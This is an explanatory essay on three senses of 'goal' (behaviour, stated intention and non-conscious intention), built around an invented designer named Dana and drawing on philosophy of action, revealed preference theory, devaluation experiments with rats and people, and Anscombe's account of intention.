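# Three senses of "goal": behaviour, stated intention and non-conscious intention

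## What does the word "goal" cover?

In everyday English, a goal is whatever an agent (a being that acts) is after. People use the word for the outcome someone's behaviour tends to bring about, for what she says she intends, and for an intention that guides her without her awareness. Usually these are the same, so it doesn't matter which one a speaker means. When they differ, two people can accept all the same facts about someone and still argue about her goal. Philosophers of action, who study what it is to do something on purpose, and experimental psychologists have both worked on such cases, often with different definitions of "goal".

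Dana, an invented example, runs a small design business and says she intends to stop working in the evenings. Yet every night at about nine she opens her laptop and works through whatever her clients have sent that day. When her partner asks why, she says she has a deadline. When the business was new, she resolved to answer every client the same day, but she hasn't thought about it for a long time.

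| Sense of "goal" | What fixes the answer | Dana's goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Behaviour | The outcome her behaviour tends to bring about | Every client has an answer before the day ends |
| Stated intention | What she says she intends | Evenings without work |
| Non-conscious intention | An intention that guides her while she is not conscious of it | To answer every client the same day, if the old resolution is still at work |

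The last row includes an "if" because nothing in the story establishes that the resolution still has any influence. It may have lost its influence years ago and left only a habit, a response that a familiar cue (nine o'clock, the sofa, the closed laptop) triggers without any goal in her mind selecting it on that occasion. Her evenings would look the same either way. So although two rows of the table name the same outcome, one describes a pattern in what she does, and the other is a claim about what produces that pattern.

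Suppose Dana's partner says "your goal is to keep the clients happy" and she replies "no, my goal is to get my evenings back". They may not be disagreeing at all, and if they are, the word "goal" doesn't make clear what about. The exchange doesn't settle whether she would still open the laptop in a week with no deadline, whether she gave up the old resolution or only stopped thinking about it, or which of the two aims she would stand by if asked to consider both. Her partner may also want to know the practical matter of which aim to hold her to.

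Dictionaries don't help much here. Dictionary.com defines *goal* as "the result or achievement toward which effort is directed" and lists both "intention" and "target" as synonyms, although an intention is a state of the person and a target is a state of affairs in the world.

### Behaviour, desire and intention

Behaviour is anything a person does that an observer could in principle record. Dana's opening the laptop and her saying "I have a deadline" are both behaviour. Psychologists who study action focus on something narrower. In *Motivation and Volition in the Course of Action*, Achtziger and Gollwitzer (2018) describe an action perspective as one that looks beyond learned habits and simple bonds between a stimulus and a response. Dana's nine o'clock routine is behaviour, but it belongs to the study of action in their sense only if something more than habit produces it.

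A behavioural goal is the outcome that an agent's behaviour tends to bring about across changed circumstances, whatever is going on inside the agent. Richard Kennaway, commenting on Sourbut's *Breaking Down Goal-Directed Behaviour* (2022), similarly describes an agent that observes the world and "varies its actions as necessary to steer the world" a certain way. Requiring the behaviour to bring about the outcome across changed circumstances excludes side effects. Dana's laptop warms the living room a little when she works in the evening, but she wouldn't run it harder on a cold night. If the internet connection failed and she went out to find another one so that the clients got their answers, that would be some reason to call the answers her behavioural goal.

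A desire is a state of wanting something. Dana can want free evenings, satisfied clients and the small relief of an empty inbox all at once, without having decided anything. Some desires hold up when the situation changes, and *To What Degree Do We Have Goals*, an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, reserves the word "preference" for these. It describes a dieter who feels the urge to eat a cookie in front of him. He would feel no urge to press a button that sent a cookie from the shop straight to his stomach, and he would gladly press one that removed the urge. A boy who wants to be an astronaut, however, would refuse to press a button that removed his wish, because then he wouldn't become an astronaut. In everyday speech people use "want" for both, and Dana's pull towards the laptop could be either kind. Whether she endorses it, meaning that she approves on reflection of being moved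 by it, is a separate question.

An intention is a state of being settled on doing something, as opposed to merely wanting it. Dana may have wanted free evenings for years before she settled on having them. Once she has settled, she stops weighing whether to have them and starts on practical matters, such as telling clients when she can be reached. A night at the laptop now counts as a lapse, which it didn't when she only wanted free evenings.

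A stated intention is what an agent says, to others or to herself, that she intends. Dana's "I'm going to stop working in the evenings" is one, and it would still be one if she only said it silently to herself. She could say it without having the intention. She might have decided to stop, but she might also be sincerely mistaking a strong wish for a decision, or saying whatever will end the conversation with her partner.

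A non-conscious intention guides action while the agent is not conscious of it. For Dana, this would be the resolution about clients, which would still be guiding her actions at nine o'clock while she thinks about deadlines. For it to count as an intention, something in her has to represent the outcome and influence what she does; it isn't enough that her behaviour happens to serve that outcome. Psychologists include this requirement in their definition of "goal".

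### The definition in psychology

The standard definition of a goal in psychology is an end state that a person represents and strives for. Noba's *Motives and Goals*, a teaching text, defines it as "the cognitive representation of a desired state", or the person's idea of how she would like things to turn out. The state can be definite, such as standing on the surface of Mars, or one that nobody ever fully reaches.

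Bargh, Gollwitzer and Oettingen recount in *Motivation* that behaviourists such as B. F. Skinner used "goal" to mean only a powerful incentive, an object or event that reliably affects what an organism does. When Skinner called food the goal of an animal running through a maze, he meant that food was known to work as an incentive and that he, as the investigator, had chosen to describe the running in relation to food. The animal did not need to have set itself an aim. Later theorists, including Albert Bandura and Walter Mischel, treated a goal as a subjective state of the individual. Mischel argued that an intention to respond in some way is a goal that a person imposes on herself, with a standard she means to meet.

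That change gave psychologists new things to study. If a goal is a representation in a person's mind, they can ask how she sets it, how she strives for it, and whether it could become active without her awareness. Asking how she sets a goal would make no sense if it were only the investigator's way of describing her behaviour. This report uses "represented goal" for an outcome that an agent represents internally and that guides its action, consciously or not.

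In *The Goal Concept* (2018), the psychologist Peter Gollwitzer reviews three theories that he helped to develop. He uses "goal" fairly consistently to mean an end state that a person has committed to reaching, though he never gives a one-line definition.

One of the theories concerns identity goals, in which the desired end state is being a certain kind of person, such as a great father or a successful lawyer. No single act achieves such a goal, and nobody achieves it completely. Dana's old resolution may have served an identity goal. If she wanted to be a designer clients can rely on, answering mail was only one of many ways to pursue that.

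Another, the Rubicon model, divides the course of an action into four phases. The person deliberates over which of her wishes are desirable and feasible, then plans, acts and evaluates the result. The model is named after the river Caesar crossed, and the crossing stands for the move from deliberating to planning, when a wish becomes a binding goal. Gollwitzer means that the person stops deliberating, which is close to being settled on something, and not that she can no longer turn back. So in his usage, Dana's longing for free evenings becomes a goal only once she has committed herself to it.

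He also corrects a misreading of the model that bears on her case. It does not imply that a person deliberates and commits herself afresh before everything she does. Many actions resume an activity that she began earlier, so she has no need to form the goal again. Dana could therefore open the laptop in the service of her old resolution without making any decision that night. (This doesn't show that she could be unaware of the resolution while it guides her. That is a separate claim and needs its own evidence.)

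The remaining theory separates goal intentions from implementation intentions. A goal intention has the form "I want to reach outcome x". An implementation intention is an if-then plan that ties a particular response to a particular situation. Dana could have resolved "I want every client to have an answer the same day" or "if I see an unread message from a client after dinner, then I will answer it at once". On Gollwitzer's account, if she has only the goal, she has to notice that she is falling short and correct for it. If she has the plan, seeing the unread message triggers the reply more or less automatically. This looks much like a habit from outside, but she would have set it up deliberately to serve a goal.

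A person can have a goal in Gollwitzer's sense and never reach it, or even get near it. He cites a correlation of only about .30 between how strongly people intend to reach a goal and whether they attain it. So free evenings can be Dana's goal in his sense while her behaviour, night after night, tends towards something else.

The psychological definition therefore excludes a bare pattern of behaviour, but it doesn't choose between the other two senses. Dana's intention to stop working would count as a goal if she has really formed it, and the old resolution would count if it is still active. *Goals, Intentions, and Behavior* (Albarracín, 2021) treats the level of conscious involvement as one of the ways goals vary, alongside their content. This is a reasonable way to organise research, but a psychologist who tells Dana that she "has the goal" of answering clients may not be telling her whether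 she could have reported that goal herself, which is what she most wants to know.

### Non-conscious intentions and sincere mistakes

"Non-conscious" is itself ambiguous, and at least three readings of it matter for Dana.

The resolution might be unattended, meaning that she isn't thinking about it at nine o'clock, but if someone asked "didn't you once promise yourself to answer everybody the same day?" she would say "yes, and I suppose I still do". Most intentions are non-conscious in this weak sense most of the time, since nobody can keep all her plans in mind at once. One commenter on *To What Degree Do We Have Goals* makes a similar point about annoyance with another person, which is conscious while one dwells on it and dormant while one thinks about how great that person is.

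The resolution might instead be unrecognised. Dana is conscious of feeling uneasy whenever a message sits unanswered, but she takes the unease for worry about the deadline and doesn't connect it with the resolution. Or the resolution might be unreportable, meaning she couldn't state it even if she were asked directly and tried hard to answer. Evidence that an intention is unattended is easy to find, but it doesn't show that the intention is unreportable.

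Descriptions of non-conscious goals often leave unclear in what sense the goal is non-conscious. Bargh and colleagues imagine a student with an examination on Monday who comes home on Friday afternoon, walks past a picture of her father, who had been her model for doing well at school, and gets out her notebook "without conscious thought". She may not have been attending to her reason for starting, or she may have had no idea that the picture had anything to do with it.

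Confabulation is a sincere explanation of one's own action or attitude that does not rest on its actual cause. If Dana opens her laptop because of the resolution or a habit, but says in good faith that she did it because of the deadline, she is confabulating. She is not lying, because a liar says what she believes to be untrue and means to mislead, and Dana believes what she says. Checking her calendar won't reveal the mistake, since the deadline may be real even if it isn't why she opened the laptop. But her explanation may also be right. If she would not have opened the laptop without the deadline, her explanation is true, and an onlooker who talks about hidden intentions is inventing them.

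One question is whether "goal" should be split into separate words for what Dana's behaviour tends towards, what she says she intends and what may be guiding her without her knowledge, or whether one word, used carefully, is enough. Another is what confabulation shows about a person's goals. If Dana is wrong about why she opened the laptop tonight, she isn't necessarily wrong about wanting her evenings free. Dana also made one resolution years ago and announces a different one now. If both are still in force, the last question is what it means for them to conflict and which of them, if either, should give way.

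## Can behaviour alone show what a goal is?

The case for inferring goals from behaviour rests on how well the inferred goals predict what someone will do. Suppose a neighbour watches Dana's flat for a month without hearing her speak. He notices that she opens the laptop at about nine, takes it to a café when the connection fails, and shuts it once the last client has an answer. He sums this up as "her goal is to answer every client before the day ends", and uses that summary to predict what she will do on later evenings.

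### The intentional stance

The philosopher of mind Daniel Dennett gave the best-known version of this case in *The Intentional Stance* (1987). He distinguishes three ways to predict what a thing will do. One can calculate from its physical make-up and the laws of nature. One can assume that it will work as designed, as people do with an alarm clock. Or one can take the intentional stance, which means treating the thing as a rational agent, working out which beliefs and desires it ought to have in its situation, and predicting that it will do whatever would best serve those desires if the beliefs were true. Someone playing a chess computer usually doesn't know how the program works, but she can predict that it will take an undefended queen, because a player who wanted to win would take it.

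Dennett holds that anything whose behaviour we can predict reliably and in detail from the intentional stance really has beliefs and desires, and that an investigator doesn't have to find some further thing inside it first. He also denies that this makes goals a matter of taste. He imagines Martians who can predict every human movement from physics alone. They could foresee exactly how a stockbroker's fingers would move as he ordered some shares, but they would miss that many other movements of his fingers or vocal cords would have placed the same order. The intentional stance reveals that pattern, which Dennett thinks exists whether or not anybody notices it.

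*Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux*, an online essay that favours Dennett's approach, points out that, unlike a behaviourist, he does ascribe beliefs and desires, and treats behaviour and circumstances only as the grounds for doing so. The essay also concedes that an investigator probably needs to know something about a system's internal structure, because that may be the only workable way to find out what it would do. This matters for the neighbour because when he says what Dana's goal is, he is making a claim about evenings he hasn't watched, such as those in a week without deadlines or after her largest client leaves.

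### Revealed preference

Economists reached a similar position. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed rebuilding consumer theory on choices alone, without utility, a supposed quantity of satisfaction that nobody could observe. If a shopper can afford either basket of goods A or basket B and takes A, she reveals a preference for A over B.

A shopper's single choice can't conflict with revealed preference theory, since whatever she takes counts as what she prefers. The theory does rule out inconsistent choices. If she takes A when she could have had B, she must not take B on another occasion when she could have had A. Suppose she has £10 to spend each day. On Monday basket A costs £10 and basket B costs £8, and she buys A. On Tuesday A costs £9 and B costs £10, and she buys B. She could afford either basket on both days, so no single stable preference between them fits what she did.

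If we judge goals by behaviour alone, what Dana says about free evenings counts for little, because every night she could have stayed on the sofa and chose the laptop instead. It is sensible not to simply take people at their word, but judging by behaviour assumes that an observer can tell what a person is choosing between.

Amartya Sen, another economist, challenged that assumption in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993) with the example of a dinner guest who is offered fruit. If one apple is left in the basket, she takes nothing, because taking the last one would be rude. If there are two, she takes one. She has chosen nothing over an apple and then an apple over nothing, which breaks the consistency condition even though her behaviour makes sense. An observer can repair the theory by treating "an apple" and "the last apple" as different options, but to do so he has to know about her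 manners, which he can't learn from her choices alone. If he may redescribe the options whenever a choice looks inconsistent, no choice can count against the theory.

Sen had also argued in the 1970s that people sometimes act from commitment, doing what they think they ought to do even though they expect to be worse off for it. Dana may answer her clients because she once promised to, and would be relieved if they released her from the promise. Her choices would look just like those of someone who loves the work.

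### The blue-minimizing robot

Scott Alexander's essay *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* describes a robot to which observers would naturally ascribe the wrong goal. The robot rolls forward, sweeps a camera around, and measures the colour of what it sees. If the blue in part of the image passes a threshold, it stops, fires a laser at that part of the scene, and moves on. That is its whole program. Anyone watching would say it is trying to rid the world of blue objects.

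Alexander then puts the robot in a room with a grey projector that casts a blue hologram five metres ahead. Every time it enters the room, the robot ignores the projector and fires at the hologram, with no effect. Something that wanted less blue in the world would destroy the projector. Next he puts a colour-inverting lens over the robot's camera, so that yellow things register as blue. The robot does nothing to prevent this or correct for it, and starts shooting yellow things.

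In Alexander's view, the robot executes a behaviour and isn't minimizing anything. A more complicated goal could be made to fit what it does, such as "minimize whatever registers as blue in the current visual system, except in the case of holograms", but he rejects this as overfitting. If there was ever a goal, it belonged to whoever built the robot, perhaps to fight enemies who wore blue uniforms and had no holograms or lenses.

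A commenter who works with control theory, the study of devices that hold some quantity near a set value, objects that this argument proves too much. Saying that the robot has no goal because it only runs a program is like saying that it has no goal because it is made of atoms. In the surroundings its designers had in mind, the robot keeps the number of blue objects near zero by firing its laser. On this view, keeping that number near zero is the robot's goal, even though the robot isn't aware of having one. If the laser couldn't destroy some objects, that would only show that the robot sometimes meets conditions it can't control, as any control system may.

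Alexander replies that nothing in the program corresponds to the number of blue objects. A robot that really had the goal of killing terrorists, he says, would resist a hacker who tried to reprogram it to make cars, since a robot that makes cars leaves more terrorists alive. The blue-shooting robot would let anybody reprogram it. He concedes that this robot has goals if "goal" is as broad as the commenter means it to be, but his point is that they don't hold up when the context changes and that the robot can't reflect on them.

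After that concession, they agree about what the robot will do in every situation either of them has described, but they disagree about which situations should count. Clearing away blue objects qualifies as the robot's behavioural goal if someone only moves the objects or adds more, but not if the circumstances include holograms. We can't tell from the word "goal" how wide the range of circumstances has to be. Another commenter suggests asking whether the means vary while the end stays fixed. That is a better test than counting successes, and the robot does badly on it because it has only one means.

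Observing behaviour in a wide range of circumstances may still not reveal whether a robot represents a goal. One of the comments describes a different robot that behaves in the same way. It models the world as a flat grid of coloured cells, predicts that any blue cell it shoots will turn some other colour, and prefers worlds with fewer blue cells. This robot has a represented goal. It also fires at the hologram and ignores the projector, because it falsely predicts that shooting the blue cells will change them. Both robots respond to the hologram in the same way and fail to reduce the blue in the room, so the test can't show that one of them was trying to.

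### Three explanations of one choice

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a mathematical version of this difficulty in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They model a person as a reward function R and a planner p. The reward function gives a number to each action in each situation and represents what she wants. The planner takes a reward function and returns a policy, which is a complete list of what she does in each situation. It represents how she gets from wanting to acting, including her biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the policy, so any pair of p and R for which p(R) equals that policy fits the evidence perfectly.

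At nine o'clock Dana can open the laptop or leave it closed, and she opens it. At least three pairs fit.

| Explanation | Reward for opening | Reward for leaving it closed | How the planner picks | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| She pursues the reward | 1 | 0 | Highest number | Opens it |
| She pursues the opposite of the reward | −1 | 0 | Lowest number | Opens it |
| She follows a fixed rule | 0 | 0 | "Open it", whatever the numbers | Opens it |

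In the middle row, she hates opening the laptop but reliably does it, and in the bottom row, nothing matters to her.

Watching her in more situations doesn't rule out any of the three explanations. If she leaves the laptop closed on her birthday, the observer gives 1 to leaving it closed on birthdays in the top row, gives −1 in the middle row, and adds a birthday clause to the fixed rule. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the complete policy, so more watching would teach him nothing, and all three explanations still fit. Any reward function fits any policy, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and returns that policy.

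Someone who wants to help a person can make a serious mistake if he infers her goals from her behaviour without assuming anything about how rational she is. For any plan he adopts, there is a reward function, compatible with everything she does, under which the plan is at least half as bad as the worst mistake he could have made.

It is natural to reply that the simplest explanation should win. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation, and find that this makes matters worse. The fixed rule needs little more than the list of what Dana does. A believable account, in which she wants free evenings but feels bound by a promise and underestimates how long her mail will take, has to describe those quirks as well, so it is longer. Reversing both the reward and the planner adds almost nothing to the length, so simplicity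 can't rule out that she wants the opposite of what she seems to want. (The argument has a loose joint, which they acknowledge. Program length depends on the programming language, and one can always invent a language in which the right answer is the shortest.)

People may still know one another's goals, but the result shows that they don't learn them from behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people often agree about who is acting irrationally, and infer that people share assumptions about what humans want and how they go wrong. The neighbour assumes that Dana isn't doing the opposite of what she wants every night. Dennett openly makes a similar assumption, since his approach starts by treating the agent as rational.

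### The devaluation test

The three explanations predict the same behaviour from Dana, but their predictions no longer all match if the reward itself changes. Suppose opening the laptop becomes unpleasant, so that its reward falls from 1 to −1, while the reward for leaving it closed stays at 0. In the top row, she now leaves it closed. In the middle row, the number for opening it rises from −1 to 1, so leaving it closed now has the lowest number, 0, and she also leaves it closed. In the bottom row, she still opens it.

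In a devaluation test, psychologists make an outcome unattractive and check whether the action that produced it declines. Adams and Dickinson reported the classic version in 1981, and *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes it. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sucrose pellets. The experimenters then let some of them eat pellets and injected them with lithium chloride, which made them ill. After several rounds, these rats ate fewer pellets. Other rats had the pellets and the illness at separate times, so that any general effect of being ill would show up in both groups. When all the rats could press the lever again, this time without receiving pellets, those that had learned to associate pellets with illness pressed less.

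The last stage has to take place without pellets. If pressing still produced them, a rat could learn during the test that pressing leads to something nasty, and stop for that reason. Without pellets, it has to rely on what it already knows. According to *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018), a rat that then presses less must know that the lever produces the pellets and be able to use its present evaluation of them to decide whether to press. Pressing less is therefore good evidence of a represented goal, and much better evidence than the pressing itself, which looks purposeful whether or not the rat represents a goal.

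Dickinson and his colleagues also found that extensively trained rats kept pressing a lever for food they no longer wanted. Researchers take this as the mark of a habit, where the sight of the lever triggers the press directly. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* reports a gentler version of the experiment, in which mice ate their fill before each test, either of the flavour they had been earning or of a different one. After brief training, they pressed less when they had filled up on the flavour they had been earning.

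A rat can fail the test for other reasons, though. In earlier experiments, Balleine and Dickinson paired sucrose with illness once and found that rats then pressed a lever less only if they had tasted the sucrose again before the test. The rats apparently had to find out that it now disgusted them. Robert Rescorla then found a decline without any second taste. To explain the difference, Balleine and colleagues trained 16 thirsty rats to pull a chain and then press a lever for sucrose, or to do the two in reverse order. Half the rats received an injection that made them ill straight after a sucrose session, and half received it six hours later, too late to connect it with the sucrose. In the test the next day, the rats injected immediately performed the second action less than the others did, but the first action just as much. In a second experiment, tasting the sucrose again reduced the first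 action too.

A rat may look goal-directed in one action and habitual in another at the same moment, even though both actions have served the same end. The apparent habit may disappear once the rat has tasted the outcome again. If an action declines after its outcome is devalued, that is good evidence about what produces the action. If it doesn't decline, the animal may have had no goal, or it may not yet have learned that the outcome has lost its appeal.

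### Looking for habits in people

If repetition turns goal-directed actions into habits in rats, it should do the same in people. Until 2018 only one experiment had shown this. As de Wit and colleagues summarise it, Tricomi and her co-workers taught 31 people to press keys for two snacks, training some for one day and others for three. Each person then ate one of the snacks until they were sick of it. After that, the people trained for three days pressed more for the snack they no longer wanted than the people trained for one day did.

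De Wit and colleagues tried five times to produce the same effect and failed each time. In one experiment, 74 students learned to press a left or right foot pedal to avoid an unpleasant shock to the wrist on that side. One group had six practice trials and the other had 99. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the students that no more shocks would come to that side. Someone acting out of habit should have kept pressing the pedal for that wrist, and the students with more practice should have done so more often, but they did not. The result was the same in another avoidance task that used a loud noise, in a game with rewards, and in two direct attempts to repeat the snack study.

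Later results are mixed. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, made pressing prevent the reward instead of reducing the reward's value, and found no sign of habit after three days of overtraining. But *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* reports success with a game on participants' own phones, where longer training made people less sensitive to devaluation. The people most engaged with the game tended to stay goal-directed, even though they had practised more. *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* says the effect of training has been repeatedly replicated in humans as well as animals, which is hard to accept given how many attempts have failed.

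This doesn't mean that people lack habits, since some 66 pedal presses in a single laboratory session are a poor imitation of years of repetition in everyday life. But psychologists have less direct evidence about how human habits form than the rat experiments might suggest. The test is also hard to interpret. De Wit and colleagues point out that someone may keep responding because her habit is strong or because her control by goals is weak, and the usual tasks can't distinguish between these explanations. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, argue that incomplete devaluation makes goal-directed actions look like habits, because a participant who still somewhat likes the snack has a good reason to keep pressing for it.

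### Making coffee without a goal

The philosopher Peter Carruthers (2025), in *Illusions of Intentionality*, thinks that much ordinary human action has no goal behind it. He describes someone who comes downstairs in the morning and, as always, reaches for the coffee pot and the grinder, takes the beans from the cupboard and grinds them. Carruthers says that walking into the kitchen set off a familiar sequence, and that she had no goal of making coffee, "either consciously or unconsciously". She had such a goal when she first did these things, but the habit now runs without it. Her actions still look like a plan carried out in a sensible order, and if asked, she will say that she wanted coffee and knew she had to grind the beans first. According to Carruthers, her explanation would be false.

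Carruthers claims that although her behaviour produces coffee every morning, she has no represented goal on that occasion. This is a much stronger claim than that she wasn't thinking about coffee. He says something similar about a hiker who turns and runs when a bear appears. Running takes her to safety, and she may say afterwards that she was desperate to get away, but Carruthers attributes it to an automatic urge set off by the sight of the bear. *Which actions?* adds that such actions can still be as fully the person's own as those she has thought about.

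The coffee example doesn't establish this by itself, because a person who did have the goal would make the same movements and give the same explanation. Carruthers has a better example, in which someone goes up to the bathroom on a gloomy afternoon to fetch nail scissors, switches on the light, and finds herself brushing her teeth. Her current goal can't explain the brushing, because she went up for the scissors. To test the coffee case, one would have to change the situation. If she found a full, hot pot already on the table and started grinding beans anyway, that would support Carruthers. If she found the grinder broken and went to borrow one from next door, a goal must have come into play at some point, though perhaps only when the routine broke down. Such tests are therefore hard to rely on, since the interruption may create the goal it was supposed to detect.

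### Is the goal in the agent or in the description?

Researchers who want to measure goal-directedness, mostly in artificial agents, disagree about where to look for it. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) examines a behavioural definition, under which a mouse in a maze is directed towards cheese to the extent that we can predict its moves well by assuming it is trying to get the cheese. The paper's main objection is that the same behaviour fits too many goals. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or only to stop being hungry. Each new experiment tells some of these goals apart but leaves finer distinctions unresolved.

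They don't think that examining an agent's internal mechanisms settles what its goal is. Very different mechanisms can make a mouse pursue cheese, and an agent's goal may depend partly on the world outside it. A mouse could represent only "something yellow" and still be going after the cheese. They also trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and tried to tell from each network's internal weights which task it had learned. They did no better than chance. They conclude that a measure of goal-directedness shows how well an observer's model fits a system, not an objective property of the system. The experiment is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion, because sorting points into groups hardly counts as pursuing a goal, and another way of reading the weights might have worked.

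Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, start from the opposite assumption, that a goal is an internal representation that combines with knowledge of the world to guide behaviour. For example, someone who wants to avoid injury and learns that stretching prevents it will start to stretch. They treat devaluation as a test of whether goals and knowledge combine in this way. But they also accept that different representations can lead to much the same behaviour. Someone who aims to eat out less and someone who aims to cook at home more may have similar weeks, though the second will find it easier to plan because she can start by thinking of a dish.

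Others try to use both kinds of evidence. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) judges an agent's actions against both the agent's internal model of the world and the world itself. The robot with the grid has to be judged this way, because its shots at the hologram make sense only given its false model. According to the paper, behavioural experiments could in principle identify a goal if the agent pursued it perfectly and generalised perfectly to new environments, and if the experimenter could observe everything and arrange any test. The paper argues that these conditions probably don't hold for language models, and they plainly don't hold for Dana.

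*A Matter of Time* (2026) gives a different answer, drawn from theoretical biology. It holds that the most basic goal is one a living system generates for itself, which is to keep itself going, and that a target set from outside by a designer or observer is a different kind of thing. That would explain why the robot's goal seems to belong to its builders. It helps less with Dana, because her survival doesn't depend on whether she answers her mail.

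Rajcic and Søgaard are right that an observer has to choose how to describe the outcome. But once he has settled on "clients have their answers" and on a particular change to Dana's circumstances, whether she still opens the laptop is a fact about her, not something he chooses.

### What a change in circumstances would show about Dana

The neighbour could learn more if he were able to interfere. Each change below is a test of a different explanation.

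| Change | What Dana does | What it supports | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The connection fails | Takes the laptop to a café | More than a fixed sequence of movements | Whether she wants the answers sent or wants to feel reliable |
| A week has no deadlines | Works as usual | Deadlines aren't needed to explain her evenings | Whether an old resolution or a habit is at work |
| Every client is away and will read nothing until Monday | Leaves the laptop closed | The value of a prompt answer affects what she does | Whether she could have said so beforehand |
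| Every client is away and will read nothing until Monday | Writes the replies anyway | Perhaps a habit | Whether she wanted an empty inbox, or hadn't taken in the news |

Consistent results would rule out many explanations. If she went to the café, worked through the week without deadlines and stopped when the clients were away, it would be unreasonable to deny that she was after prompt answers, at least if we make the ordinary assumption that people don't pursue the opposite of what they want. The evidence would then favour a represented goal as well as a behavioural one.

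It wouldn't show whether she was conscious of that goal at nine o'clock, or whether she would endorse it. A woman who was glad to serve her clients might pass and fail the same tests as one who felt trapped by an old promise. The neighbour would have to ask her which she is.

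## What does a stated intention tell us?

If the neighbour asks Dana what she is trying to achieve, she will probably say "I'm going to stop working in the evenings". People use sentences like this in at least four ways. Dana may be reporting a state of mind, predicting what she will do, committing herself to doing it, or presenting herself as someone who has her life in order, and she may well be doing all four at once.

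| What Dana does in saying it | What makes it fail |
| --- | --- |
| Reports a state of mind | She isn't settled on stopping when she speaks |
| Predicts her behaviour | She goes on working in the evenings |
| Commits herself | Nobody takes her to have given her word, or she gives it and breaks it |
| Presents herself in a good light | Her listener doesn't believe her, or isn't impressed |

If Dana says at breakfast that she is going to stop, and means it, but has forgotten by nine, her report of her intention was true but her prediction was false. If she says it only to end an argument, her report is false, but a partner who bought cinema tickets because of it can still complain that she broke her word. So "you said you were going to stop" could mean that she lied, was wrong about herself, let somebody down, or was showing off.

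Masicampo and Baumeister (2013), in *Conscious thought does not guide moment-to-moment actions*, argue that much conscious thinking is for talking, and that people who share their intentions can reach agreements and plan together. If they are right, commitment is more than a side effect of reporting an intention. Dana may put hers into words in large part so that other people can plan around her.

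### Anscombe and the question "Why?"

Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) begins by distinguishing "I am going to be sick", which is normally a prediction, from "I am going to take a walk", which normally expresses an intention. Both are about the future and can turn out false, but people support them differently. If Dana says "I'll be on the laptop again tonight, I always am", she is predicting from evidence, just as the neighbour would. If she says "I'm going to leave it closed, because I want to talk to you", she is giving a reason for leaving it closed rather than evidence that it will stay closed.

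For Anscombe, an action is intentional if it makes sense to ask the agent "Why are you doing that?" and expect a reason for acting. The agent can reject the question by saying that she didn't know she was doing it, or that it was involuntary. "No particular reason" counts as an answer, not a rejection. Suppose Dana's typing keeps her partner awake. If asked why she is keeping her partner awake, she may say she didn't know she was. She is typing intentionally but not keeping her partner awake intentionally, though there is only one action. In Anscombe's view, an action has many descriptions, and the agent may know it under some and not others.

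We can keep asking why someone is doing something, and the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* explains that the answers eventually go beyond anything that is happening now. Dana is typing because she is answering a client, and she is answering him because she is going to ask him for more work next month. If the question "Why?" applies to what a speaker says she will do, she has expressed an intention and not merely made a prediction.

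Anscombe sees no sharp line between "I am doing A" and "I am going to do A" as answers to the question. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she seems to explain intention without treating it as a mental state, whereas most philosophers since Donald Davidson have treated it as one. Defining an intention as a state of being settled follows the majority view. If Anscombe is right, Dana's statement is not mainly a report of a mental state.

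### The shopping list

People can usually say how their legs are crossed without looking. Anscombe calls this knowledge without observation, and she thinks people know their intentional actions in a similar way. Dana knows that she is writing to a client without inferring it from watching her fingers, while the neighbour has to make some such inference.

Anscombe illustrates the difference with a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and records everything he buys. Suppose the man's list has butter on it and he comes home with margarine. He made a mistake in his shopping, and it would be absurd to fix it by changing "butter" to "margarine" on the list. If the detective wrote "butter", the mistake is in the record, and he should correct it.

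Dana's intention works like the shopping list, and the neighbour's notebook works like the detective's record. If Dana intends to keep her laptop closed tonight, and the neighbour has written that it will stay closed, he should correct his notebook when she opens it. She has no such reason to change her intention. If she still intended to keep the laptop closed, she should have done so.

The fault can also lie in the list. Anscombe says that if someone goes shopping in Oxford with a list that includes tackle for catching sharks, nobody will blame him for coming home without it. Dana's plan might have the same fault if her contracts oblige her to answer emergencies at night. She can also cross something off, because it is her list, and then not doing it is no mistake. If she never meant to stop, she had no list and only told her partner she had one.

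Philosophers have objected most to the claim about knowledge. Frey (2016), in *Action, Practical Knowledge, and the Good*, reports that many of them think people often do things intentionally without knowing it. Davidson's example is a man who presses hard on a form to make ten carbon copies. He doubts that the pressure is reaching the last sheet, but if it is, he is making ten copies intentionally, and he can't know this without looking. Newstead (2009), in *Interpreting Anscombe's Intention §32ff*, defends Anscombe by stressing that the knowledge is practical, meaning that it belongs to the person acting and not to a spectator.

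Anscombe's defenders disagree about how much practical knowledge covers. Many read her as saying that it is partly independent of what happens, so Dana could have it even if her reply never left the outbox. Eylem Ozaltun thinks this is a misreading, and that Anscombe meant knowledge of what happens. The weaker reading is easier to believe, but it makes Dana's knowledge less useful to anyone who wants to know what she got done.

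Even on the stronger reading, Anscombe's account doesn't make Dana an authority on what she will do next week or on all her motives. When she answers "Why?" with "I have a deadline", she shows that she takes herself to be working for a reason. But she may be confabulating, so the deadline may not be why she is working.

### Making up one's mind, and living up to it

Asking Dana about her intention may change it. Richard Moran argues in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001) that a person often answers "what do I intend?" by making up her mind. If someone asks Dana whether she intends to work tonight, she normally considers whether to do so and decides, rather than searching her memory or reviewing her recent conduct. On Moran's view, she has special authority about what she intends because the matter is up to her, not because she has a better view of her own mind than other people do.

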